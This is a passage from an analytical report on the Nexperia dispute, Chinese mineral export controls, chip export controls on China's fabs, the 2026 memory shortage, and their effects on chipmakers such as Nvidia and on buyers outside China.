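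The rule had a larger effect through decisions people made in anticipation of it. The court found indications that Nexperia's chief executive changed its strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". At a hearing in January 2026, his lawyer disclosed that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to lower the risk of being blacklisted by the United States. Other executives had not known of the plan, called Project Rainbow, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). Taylor Wessing (2025) also treats the coming 50 percent rule as background to the court case.

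But the American threat does not explain all of the conflict. The court also found that the company had mishandled a conflict of interest, and one allegation was that Zhang had placed large orders with another company he owned. His colleagues could have gone to court over that even if the United States had never listed Wingtech. The Dutch government describes its order as a response to his conduct, and the court says the government's order played no part in its decision.

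The evidence best supports the view that each government's step made the next more likely but not inevitable. BIS could have stopped this sequence at the start, because its rule allowed it to exempt an affiliate. The Dutch had been asking for such an exemption for a company that supplied carmakers worldwide.

### Nexperia at the end of 2026

Nexperia has in effect split into two companies. It lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and booked $1.18 billion of one-off losses for the year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue was $2.04 billion, only 1 percent lower than in 2024, but the annual figure doesn't show the full disruption, which began only in the last quarter. Operating income before one-off items was about $414 million. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia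 and the Philippines and buying more from outside manufacturers.

The Chinese unit has found its own wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant. It has also made small batches on 12-inch wafers, a size the Dutch parent does not produce. Early in 2026 it said it had delivered more than 11 billion chips to over 800 customers since mid-October 2025. That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit. The shortage fell mainly on buyers abroad, and if the figure is roughly right, many customers inside China never lost their supply.

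Wingtech is suing for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China.

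The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they want a majority or minority stake, but deny preparing to sell a majority. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials refuse to hand back control, citing among other reasons the risk from "export controls and other policies" in the countries where Nexperia does business.

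The suspended rule explains part of that concern. The court took away Wingtech's votes, but under its ruling the shares still belong to Yuching, Wingtech's holding company, and the Affiliates Rule depends on ownership. On a plain reading, Nexperia would therefore come under Wingtech's restrictions as soon as the suspension ends on 10 January, and the temporary licence that once protected its European factories has expired. A sale that took Wingtech below 50 percent or an exemption from BIS would solve the problem.

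### China's controls on minerals

China's controls on minerals affect far more companies than its ban on Nexperia's exports did. According to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. It was also the largest producer of germanium.

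The table gives each control's status on 4 December 2026.

| Materials | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium | Licence for every destination since August 2023; ban on sales to the US from December 2024 | Ban suspended to 27 January 2027; licence still needed |
| Antimony and superhard materials | Licence for every destination since September 2024; ban on sales to the US from December 2024 | Ban suspended to 27 January 2027; licence still needed |
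| Graphite | Licence since December 2023; stricter checks on US buyers from December 2024 | Stricter checks suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Licence for every destination since April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Announced 9 October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| All dual-use goods for US military users | Ban since December 2024 | In force |

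Gallium goes into phone chargers and radio chips, germanium into infrared lenses, and antimony into lead-acid batteries. The BIS package issued just before China's December 2024 ban on these metals also put Wingtech on the Entity List.

Antimony cost about $12,000 a tonne in Europe at the start of 2024 and about $60,000 by mid-2025. Chinese buyers paid roughly half the European price by then, which suggests that China's export controls caused much of the difference. Falling mine output and demand from solar-glass makers had already pushed the price up before China required licences, so the controls did not cause all of the rise. Germanium rose from around $1,500 a kilogram in 2023 to nearly $5,000 by September 2025.

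The ban created shortages in the United States, and some companies brought the metals in through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped within months, although neither country mines much antimony. Chinese officials therefore have a diversion problem much like the one BIS has with chips, and the longer route raises prices for civilian buyers.

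The loss to the American economy as a whole was probably small. In late 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 percent of the total. Chipmakers would bear a large part of the loss, and a small firm that makes infrared lenses might have no other source of germanium.

China's controls on rare earths did more visible harm to civilians. In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for seven of these metals, which go into the strong magnets used in car motors, power steering and wind turbines. Exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about 74 percent lower than a year before. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week and Suzuki paused production of its Swift. China had not banned the magnets, but delays in licensing held up supplies. European parts makers said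 in June that China had approved only about a quarter of several hundred licence applications.

The October 2025 measures, announced ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, went further and copied American methods. China claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value, compared with the 25 percent threshold that BIS usually applies to American parts. It would also normally refuse licences to companies at least 50 percent owned by parties on its control lists.

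### The truce and its deadlines

According to Crowell & Moring, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule under the Busan truce in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths. In November 2026 both governments extended the arrangement to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that this suspends only the restrictions aimed at the United States and leaves China's export control system in place.

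If talks fail, the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 controls could return on almost the same day, and the metals ban could follow a little over two weeks later. Several disputes could upset the talks. China says the American rule on rented computing power violated the two presidents' agreement, and it has warned of countermeasures. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The MATCH Act on chipmaking machines would add another dispute if it passes.

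Companies also face legal risk in China for obeying American rules. A 2021 Chinese law forbids organisations to carry out foreign governments' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and lets those who suffer losses sue in Chinese courts. In 2026 Beijing added decrees against firms that comply with foreign sanctions. If the Affiliates Rule returned, a German supplier with a factory in Shanghai might have to stop selling American-made parts to a listed company's subsidiary, and could then be sued in China for doing so. Wingtech has likewise sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, accusing them of discrimination.

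A large company can limit that risk by running its Chinese business separately, with its own suppliers and customers. Nexperia's customers suffered from an unplanned separation of this kind. A smaller company may leave the Chinese market or drop its American components.

### Would China have used its minerals anyway?

The retaliation can be read as evidence that chip controls cost more than US officials expected. The timing supports this reading, since China's metals ban came one day after a BIS package and its October 2025 controls came ten days after the Affiliates Rule. Washington then gave up the rule to get the rare-earth controls suspended. BIS had estimated the rule's burden at 245 applications a year. If the rule accounted for even a tenth of Honda's forecast loss, it cost that company about $100 million.

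The other reading is that China would have used these supplies as pressure sooner or later. It held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat, twelve years before the first American controls on AI chips. China imposed the April 2025 licences in response to tariffs, so the car plant closures that spring were not an effect of chip controls. It had also spent years building its own export control system. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, said in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the mineral controls mainly protect national security and stability. That claim is hard to reconcile with a ban on one country that Beijing suspends whenever trade talks go well.

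Timing alone cannot settle the question, since a government that wants to restrict mineral exports can wait for a good excuse. But China has a reason not to restrict them without provocation. Each restriction raises prices abroad and encourages other countries to open mines and refineries, which weakens the next restriction. China also did not respond to every American measure by restricting minerals. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its metals ban less than a week after the rule on rented computing power took effect.

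Most likely, China would have used its minerals in some disputes anyway, and chip controls affected when it did so and which materials it chose. The controls therefore caused part of the loss from the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 measures, while the tariffs caused the April 2025 losses. The Nexperia ban is the hardest to explain as something China would have done anyway. Simple car parts are not scarce minerals whose world supply China dominates, and Beijing had no evident reason to block Nexperia's diodes until the Dutch government took control of the company.

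## Factories in China that make memory and ordinary chips

The Nexperia dispute cut off one company's diodes and transistors. Controls on chipmaking tools could affect many more ordinary chips, because factories in China make a large share of the world's memory and many of the simpler processors in cars and appliances. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own some of these factories, and Chinese companies own most of the others.

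### What the factories make

Mature-node factories use many of the same machines as advanced ones, so controls on those machines affect both. Memory factories are even more exposed. Samsung's NAND factory in Xi'an had already reached 128 layers, the threshold for the advanced-node rule, before its latest upgrade. An American supplier would therefore need permission to send it even a spare valve, although the factory's chips go into ordinary phones, laptops and servers.

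The market research firm TrendForce (2026) estimates that China accounted for 30 to 35 percent of Samsung's NAND output in 2025. TrendForce also projected that 35 to 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM would come from China that year. Both companies make general-purpose memory there and HBM elsewhere.

The table multiplies these percentages by each company's share of world revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The revenue shares are TrendForce figures reported by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* for DRAM and *最新記憶體產業研究！全產品漲價助攻 Kioxia重回全球排名第三* for NAND. The results are rough because they combine output in one year with revenue in another. The figure for CXMT comes from The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) and the one for YMTC from Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*.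 The foundry figures are industry estimates for 2025.

| Factory or company | Main product | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 8–10% of the world's NAND |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 10–11% of the world's DRAM |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | Part of SK Hynix's 18% of the world's NAND |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic, 16 nanometres and older | About 3% of TSMC's capacity |
| CXMT | DRAM | 9% of world revenue |
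| YMTC | NAND | 14% of the world's NAND |
| SMIC | Logic, mostly mature-node | About 5% of world foundry revenue |
| Hua Hong | Mature-node logic and power chips | About 2.5% of world foundry revenue |

Factories in China make about a fifth of the world's DRAM and more than a fifth of its NAND. SMIC and Hua Hong supply more ordinary chips than their revenue suggests, because a wafer of older chips sells for a fraction of the price of a wafer of advanced ones.

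### Foreign-owned factories and the yearly licence

For years the foreign-owned factories had general permission to receive approved goods under the validated end-user programme, which BIS created in 2007. Officials from several departments vet a factory once, and its suppliers can then ship it those goods without applying for licences. The first companies to qualify included SMIC and a predecessor of Hua Hong.

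When BIS introduced the advanced-node rule in October 2022, it gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permissions to keep their Chinese factories supplied. In 2023 it widened SK Hynix's validated status, which in effect let the company bring in American tools indefinitely (Nam 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Samsung received similar treatment.

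In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would end the validated end-user (VEU) arrangement, which it called a "loophole" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities*, 2025). The bureau's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed this status from Samsung's factory in Xi'an and both of SK Hynix's factories, with effect from 31 December. TSMC's factory in Nanjing lost its status on the same date.

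BIS expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year, equal to about 3 percent of those it processed in 2025. At its estimate of 29.7 minutes each, exporters would spend 495 hours a year on them. This total covers filling in forms but not the time a factory spends waiting for a part.

BIS issued one-year licences for 2026 that each cover many suppliers. TSMC's licence lets it receive controlled goods "without the need for individual vendor licenses", according to a company statement that SoylentNews reposted from Tom's Hardware. The paperwork is probably lighter than BIS predicted, but the factories have less certainty. Nam reports that SK Hynix's licence limits quantities and excludes equipment for upgrades or expansion. The company has to predict a year ahead which parts will wear out. In early November 2026 it was still negotiating its 2027 licence.

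#### Upgrades and the empty building in Dalian

Samsung has nevertheless upgraded its Xi'an factory from 128-layer to 236-layer NAND and plans to move a second plant there to 286 layers, according to TrendForce. It is unclear how this fits with a ban on upgrades. Some of the machines may have arrived before the old status ended, or come from suppliers outside the United States. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies plan to spend more on their Chinese NAND lines through 2027, even as access to Western tools becomes harder to predict.

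Upgrades matter to ordinary buyers because they are the quickest way to get more memory from an existing factory. A 236-layer wafer can hold up to 84 percent more data than a 128-layer one if the cells are the same size. The change reduces output at first. TrendForce's *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026) cites a Korean report that Xi'an's production fell by about 5 to 6 percent from roughly 150,000 wafers a month, a loss of 7,500 to 9,000 wafers a month.

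SK Hynix also wants to install machines in an empty clean room, a dust-free hall for chipmaking, at its Dalian factory. It argues that this is not an expansion because the building already exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the company in October that the United States would not allow American tools to upgrade or expand the factory, although BIS has not formally refused a licence, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK Hynix also needs the Treasury to waive its limits on investment in China. Treasury officials are waiting to see what the Commerce Department does, according to 凤凰网's *美国推迟SK海力士大连工厂设备出口许可 纽约450亿美元建厂计划遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting.

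SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York State and wants to pay for them partly with earnings from Dalian. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment it needs. The argument has some merit, but SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so Dalian is not its only source of money. New machines would also add to China's chipmaking capacity whether they went into an empty room or a new one, so BIS has reason to doubt that the distinction matters.

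The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix have tested Chinese tools, which cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, in case American limits on exports and servicing tighten, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Orders from two of the world's best memory makers would give Chinese toolmakers experience they have so far lacked.

### The exception for less advanced Chinese factories

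Chinese-owned factories never had such broad permission after 2022, but BIS left a narrow opening for some that make older chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility, for factories that are on the Entity List but do not currently make advanced-node chips. It made only one of them eligible at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)*, in the version last updated in February 2025, sets these conditions:

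- The exception excludes the most tightly controlled tools, and the factory cannot use goods received under it to install, run or repair the advanced tools it already owns.
- The supplier notifies BIS 45 days before each shipment and reports each machine within 30 days of installing it.
- Every February the supplier confirms that the machines are not making advanced chips. It does so for as long as it services them or for at least five years after the last service.

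BIS expected 306 advance notices a year under the exception. The 45-day notice period suits planned purchases, but a factory that loses a pump on a line for refrigerator chips would have to wait that long for a replacement, unless it had a spare or bought one from a supplier outside the rules. For some other factories listed that month, BIS agreed to review applications for less critical tools case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

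Under the same rule, if a bridge or passage lets wafers move between a mature-node building and one that makes advanced chips, BIS tells exporters to treat the two as a single advanced factory unless they can show that the mature-node line is separate. BIS wanted to stop companies from ordering tools for one building and using them in the other. But factories often connect their buildings to share equipment, so the controls can also cover lines that make only car chips.

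### When servicing stops

The United States already restricts American servicing of advanced Chinese factories, and the MATCH Act would extend those limits to foreign toolmakers. How much a factory would lose depends on which maintenance stops and how soon the factory needs it.

Lithography machines drift out of calibration as their lenses heat up and their moving parts wear. Engineers have to measure and correct the errors to keep successive patterns aligned. Local staff can do much of the routine work, but the toolmaker's specialists usually handle the difficult faults.

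**Spare parts.** Plasma erodes parts inside etching machines, and factories replace some of them every few weeks or months. Other parts last for years.

Many chipmaking tools need software keys to unlock functions or diagnose faults. BIS clarified in December 2024 that it controls these keys in the same way as the tools or programs they unlock, including keys that renew an existing licence to use them. A factory that owns a working machine can therefore still need American permission to keep using its software.

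IO+ estimates that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months but gives no author, data or method for the estimate. The range is plausible for at least one major part, the chamber that generates the laser light in a modern immersion machine. The laser fires up to 6,000 pulses a second, or about 47 billion a year if it fires a quarter of the time, and suppliers rate the chamber for tens of billions of pulses. Without a replacement, the machine would stop after roughly a year. A factory with spare chambers or idle machines to strip for parts would last longer, while one that needed a rare part sooner could lose a machine within weeks.

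YMTC's experience suggests that a partial withdrawal of foreign suppliers does much less damage than a full one. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out in October 2022, and BIS put the company on the Entity List two months later. YMTC has since become the third-largest NAND maker by shipments. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service their machines, so the case doesn't show what would happen if every foreign supplier left. The restrictions may still have slowed YMTC's progress. *Fab Tracker October 2025* (2025), an investor document, says they made it harder for the company to make chips with more than 300 layers.

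Poor maintenance would also affect some chips much more than others. A simple model of yield assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

Yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

Suppose that worse maintenance raises the defect rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimetre.

| Chip | Area (mm²) | Yield before | Yield after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car microcontroller | 30 | 97% | 86% |
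| Memory chip | 70 | 93% | 70% |
| Large AI processor | 600 | 55% | 5% |

These figures are illustrative. Memory makers build in spare cells and AI chip designers can switch off damaged sections, so both would lose fewer chips than the model predicts. The pattern still holds, and older processes also tolerate larger alignment errors. A slow decline in maintenance would therefore hurt AI chips first, which is the purpose of the controls.

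The small size of ordinary chips doesn't protect their production when machines stop altogether. A 28-nanometre factory without a working lithography machine can't make car chips. Companies would also have to decide which products to make on the machines that still worked, and the Chinese government could press them to put AI and military chips first.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Any loss of memory production would have worsened a severe shortage. The table shows TrendForce's figures for world DRAM revenue. The first comes from *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), and the second applies the growth rate in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The figures for early 2026 are calculated from the company revenues and market shares in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

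| Quarter | World DRAM revenue |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $41 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $54 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $97 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $155 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $193 billion |

Higher prices account for nearly all of this growth. Counterpoint puts third-quarter revenue 369 percent above a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4 percent (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). If the 4 percent is also a yearly figure, average prices were about 4.5 times as high. If it is a quarterly figure, prices still rose far faster than shipments.

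AI demand was the main cause of the rise in memory prices. North American cloud companies signed multiyear supply contracts and then ordered still more server memory, which TrendForce gives as the chief reason for the third quarter's price rise. AI servers took 48 percent of all NAND in the second quarter, Tom's Hardware reports. Memory makers also reduced the supply of ordinary memory by giving factory capacity to HBM.

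Buyers of phones and computers had to compete for the remaining memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* describes customers switching to smaller memory modules to stay within their budgets. In December, TrendForce said phone and computer makers were close to the most they could pay, but still expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

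Older memory, which goes into televisions, routers and cars, became scarce because the three largest makers moved production to newer types. Two smaller Taiwanese companies still make it, and their DRAM revenue rose in the third quarter, by 60 percent at Nanya and 49 percent at Winbond. CXMT also grew in phone memory, and TrendForce's *CXMT* attributes part of that growth to a shortage that arose when Korean and American suppliers shifted their production.

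#### How much the controls contributed

The controls cannot have started the shortage. Most of them were already in place in 2023, when memory makers had too much stock and prices were falling. Demand from AI data centres then rose. CXMT also grew under the controls, from less than 1 percent of the DRAM market in 2023 to 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026).

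The controls could still have made the shortage worse by keeping CXMT from growing as much. CXMT has 9 percent of the market, so if the controls reduced its output by a quarter, the world's DRAM supply would have been about 3 percent larger without them. Demand for memory responds little to price in the short run, so this estimate assumes that 1 percent more supply lowers the price by 4 percent. The price would then have been about 11 percent lower. With the price before the rise set at 100, it would have reached about 400 instead of 450, so the controls would account for a seventh of the rise. If they reduced CXMT's output by only a tenth, they would account for about a twentieth.

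Both figures depend on guesses about how CXMT would have developed without the controls, and its revenue share probably understates its share of memory shipped, since it sells little HBM. The controls also make it hard for CXMT to produce HBM, which may have helped civilian users by keeping the company making the ordinary memory that phones and computers need. That benefit is shrinking, as CXMT's server revenue overtook its phone revenue for the first time in 2026.

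The Korean factories are the larger risk. If BIS refused the 2027 licences and SK Hynix eventually lost its output in Wuxi, the world's DRAM supply would fall by about a tenth. On the same assumption about demand, prices would rise by about half. The factory would keep running after 1 January because it holds spare parts and can buy some tools elsewhere. But buyers expecting a loss of that size would start stockpiling immediately, which would raise prices before production fell.

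### Could the controls cause a glut?

Some governments and chipmakers worry about a glut of ordinary chips rather than a shortage. A Chinese company that cannot buy the tools for advanced chips but still receives state support has a reason to build factories for ordinary ones. The new factories could push prices below what companies elsewhere need to survive.

China's chipmaking capacity is growing. In 2024 the trade association SEMI forecast that China would have almost a third of the world's capacity by the end of 2025. SMIC and Hua Hong lead the expansion in large-wafer production, and smaller firms are adding lines for power and analogue chips, according to TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025). In memory, Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to process up to 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. It also expects CXMT's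 shipments to grow by 40 percent a year from 2025, which would multiply them by 2.7 in three years.

It is much harder to show that the controls caused this. China has subsidised chipmaking on a large scale since 2014, and SMIC announced large 28-nanometre factories in Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2020 and 2021, before the October 2022 rules. Earlier American restrictions on SMIC may have influenced some of those plans, but China has also built more solar panel factories than the world needs without export controls prompting it. The controls probably shifted money from advanced chips to older ones and brought tool purchases forward.

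There was no general glut of chips by late 2025. SMIC reported using 95.8 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of that year, and Hua Hong 109.5 percent, which means it ran its lines beyond their rated output. A glut in memory would most likely come after the present shortage. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan from investors in July 2026 and is spending its profits on new factories that will still be producing when AI demand slows. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that Chinese suppliers can put pressure on prices without flooding foreign markets. If they win Chinese customers from Samsung and Micron, those companies have to sell more memory elsewhere.

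Lower prices would benefit buyers at first, but foundries and memory makers outside China would lose sales and might close factories or cancel new ones. Buyers would then depend more on suppliers that Beijing can order to stop exporting, as it did with Nexperia. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded that China's support for mature chips harmed American commerce, and announced a tariff on Chinese chips that would stay at zero until June 2027.

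Stricter controls on chipmaking tools would limit the glut, but only by reducing the supply of chips for cars and appliances, including those that Chinese factories sell in China.

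## Effects on chipmakers and on buyers outside China

Export controls cause chipmakers and equipment makers to lose sales, and sometimes force them to write off stock they made for China. Buyers elsewhere could gain, because they are waiting for many of the same chips. Whether a blocked sale to China shortens their wait depends on what limits production.

### What the companies reported

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to 27 April 2025 before the licence requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion (Nvidia 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first announced. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

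The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall* reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the next quarter, which leaves about $600 million. Fortune (2025) reports that none of this came from China, so it must have come from customers elsewhere. The H20 lost most of its market because Nvidia had designed it for Chinese buyers, who were no longer buying it.

Nvidia's revenue still rose 65 percent, to $215.9 billion, in the year to January 2026. If it had kept losing $8 billion in sales a quarter until then, the losses would total about $26.5 billion, or 11 percent of its potential revenue. This assumes that Nvidia could have made all those H20s without making fewer of its other chips, which is doubtful. The Energy Mag reports a similar reduction in Nvidia's pay plan, where the H20 controls lowered the highest revenue target for the year from $190 billion to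 $160 billion. Nvidia beat even the original target.

Growth has since sped up, with Nvidia reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103 percent in a year. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 percent of that, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. China's share is larger if it includes every product. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia sold $12.4 billion to customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, or 7 percent of its revenue, compared with 15 percent a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). These sales include gaming cards, as well as orders from Chinese server makers even if the servers go to Europe.

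AMD lost less. It took charges of about $800 million in spring 2025 on the MI308, an accelerator it had designed for China, and expected the controls to reduce its sales that year by $1.5 billion. It later obtained licences, sold some of the chips and reversed about $360 million of the charges. Its revenue for 2025 was $34.6 billion, up 34 percent.

American makers of chipmaking equipment had to forecast their losses within weeks of the October 2022 rules. The table compares those forecasts with the revenue the companies later reported.

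| Company | Expected loss of sales | Revenue in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Up to $2.5 billion, fiscal 2023 | $26.5 billion, up 3% |
| Lam Research | $2.0–2.5 billion, 2023 | $14.3 billion, down 25% |
| KLA | $600–900 million, 2023 | $9.7 billion, down 8% |

Lam's revenue fell by about twice the loss it had expected from the controls, mainly because memory makers around the world cut spending that year. Toolmakers sold more in China than before. Applied Materials' sales there rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2022 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024, as mature-node factories expanded and stocked up. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, earned less than a quarter of its revenue in China in the year to March 2023 and more than 40 percent in each of the next two years, although Japan's own controls began in July 2023. The forecasts may have been right about the sales lost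 because advanced factories could no longer buy, but other Chinese customers more than made up for them.

That surge came partly from customers buying early, so some of the loss may still be to come. Controls based on ownership could also cover the mature-node customers. In October 2025, Applied Materials and Lam each expected the Affiliates Rule to reduce their sales by about $600 million over the following year.

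### Studies of suppliers and their customers

Company accounts cannot show what would have happened without the controls. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a New York Federal Reserve staff paper, addresses this problem by comparing companies that lost a customer because of the controls with similar companies that did not.

They collected the names of 732 Chinese companies and institutions on the Entity List and two related BIS lists, and matched them with a database of suppliers and customers. They then compared each American supplier of a listed customer with other exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before the listing to three years after. They found four main effects:

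- **Chinese customers:** affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones.
- **Other customers:** the suppliers did not gain a significant number of American customers to replace those they lost, and did not shift towards allied countries.
- **Share prices:** the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than the market's movements would predict. That is $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them.
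- **Business:** revenue, profit and employment fell compared with similar companies, and banks tightened their lending. Capital spending did not fall significantly.

The first result is good evidence of over-compliance. Suppliers stopped selling to companies they could still lawfully supply, probably because they feared that the goods would be passed on or that BIS would list those customers next.

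The $130 billion figure is the total that investors expected suppliers to lose over 250 events between 2010 and 2022, and it includes many companies outside the chip industry. The accounting data also end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the period of controls on AI chips.

The comparison could exaggerate the loss. If an affected supplier dropped an unlisted Chinese customer and a rival in the comparison group took the order, the gap between the two would widen even though American industry as a whole had lost nothing. The database also relies largely on public disclosures, so a supplier that stopped mentioning a Chinese customer could look like one that had stopped selling to it. For the business results, the economists left out the 17 cases, out of 156, in which a customer's first listing was not the one that moved the supplier's share price most. They say including these cases gives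 similar but less precise results.

The finding that suppliers could not replace Chinese customers applies better to ordinary times than to the present AI boom. When export controls remove a customer, a company loses the whole sale if it has spare capacity but can sell to the next buyer if it has a waiting list. Nvidia had a waiting list in 2025, but it could not easily sell its H20 chips to the buyers on it.

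Crosignani and colleagues also studied substitution in China. Listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. The comparison does not measure whether the replacement goods were as good. In a follow-up paper, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds holding shares in the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns. The funds' managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

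The industry's main long-term argument against the controls is that losing Chinese revenue would reduce research and eventually weaken the lead the controls are meant to protect. In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that losing the whole Chinese market would reduce American chip companies' sales by about $77 billion in the first year and their research spending by $14 billion, about a quarter of their total research spending. The drop in research spending is 18 percent of the drop in sales, close to the share of revenue that the industry normally spends on research. The estimate therefore assumes, without testing, that research spending falls in proportion to sales.

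Nvidia spent $4.0 billion on research in the quarter of the H20 charge, 47 percent more than a year earlier. A toolmaker with slower growth might have to cut research spending. In a 2024 model by Liu and colleagues, cited by Crosignani and colleagues, broad restrictions on chips could leave the United States better off once the technology that passes to China is counted as well as the sales. The result depends on how much technology the model assumes would pass.

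### What limits the supply of accelerators

Nvidia needs three scarce inputs for each accelerator, and the scarcest sets the number it can make:

Accelerators = the smallest of (wafers ÷ wafers per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ capacity per chip)

Here, "wafers" means wafers made with TSMC's most advanced processes. Selling a chip to China leaves fewer chips for other buyers only if their chips need the same scarce input. Nvidia's products share scarce inputs to different degrees.

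| Product | TSMC process | Memory | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 5-nanometre family | 6 stacks of HBM3E | Yes |
| B200 | 5-nanometre family | 8 stacks of HBM3E | Yes |
| Rubin | 3-nanometre family | 8 stacks of HBM4 | Yes |
| Blackwell graphics cards | 5-nanometre family | Ordinary graphics memory | No |

If memory is the scarcest input, Nvidia can make 75,000 fewer B200s for every 100,000 H200s it makes for China. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), buyers elsewhere lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains, because the older H200 provides less computing power per stack of memory.

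If wafers are scarcest instead, the loss is smaller. A B200 contains two dies, each about the size of the H200's single die, so making 100,000 H200s displaces 50,000 B200s. Those B200s would still have about 1.1 times the TPP of the H200s that China receives. Graphics cards for China compete with the B200 for wafers but not for HBM or advanced packaging. When HBM or packaging is the limit, Nvidia can sell the cards without making fewer B200s, although their graphics memory uses capacity at memory factories.

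Rubin competes less directly with the H200 for production capacity, because TSMC makes the two on different processes. But the same companies make HBM3E and HBM4, largely from the same kinds of memory wafers, and TSMC can convert some packaging lines between products. A decision to keep making H200s would therefore reduce Rubin output gradually, as suppliers plan their next few months of production.

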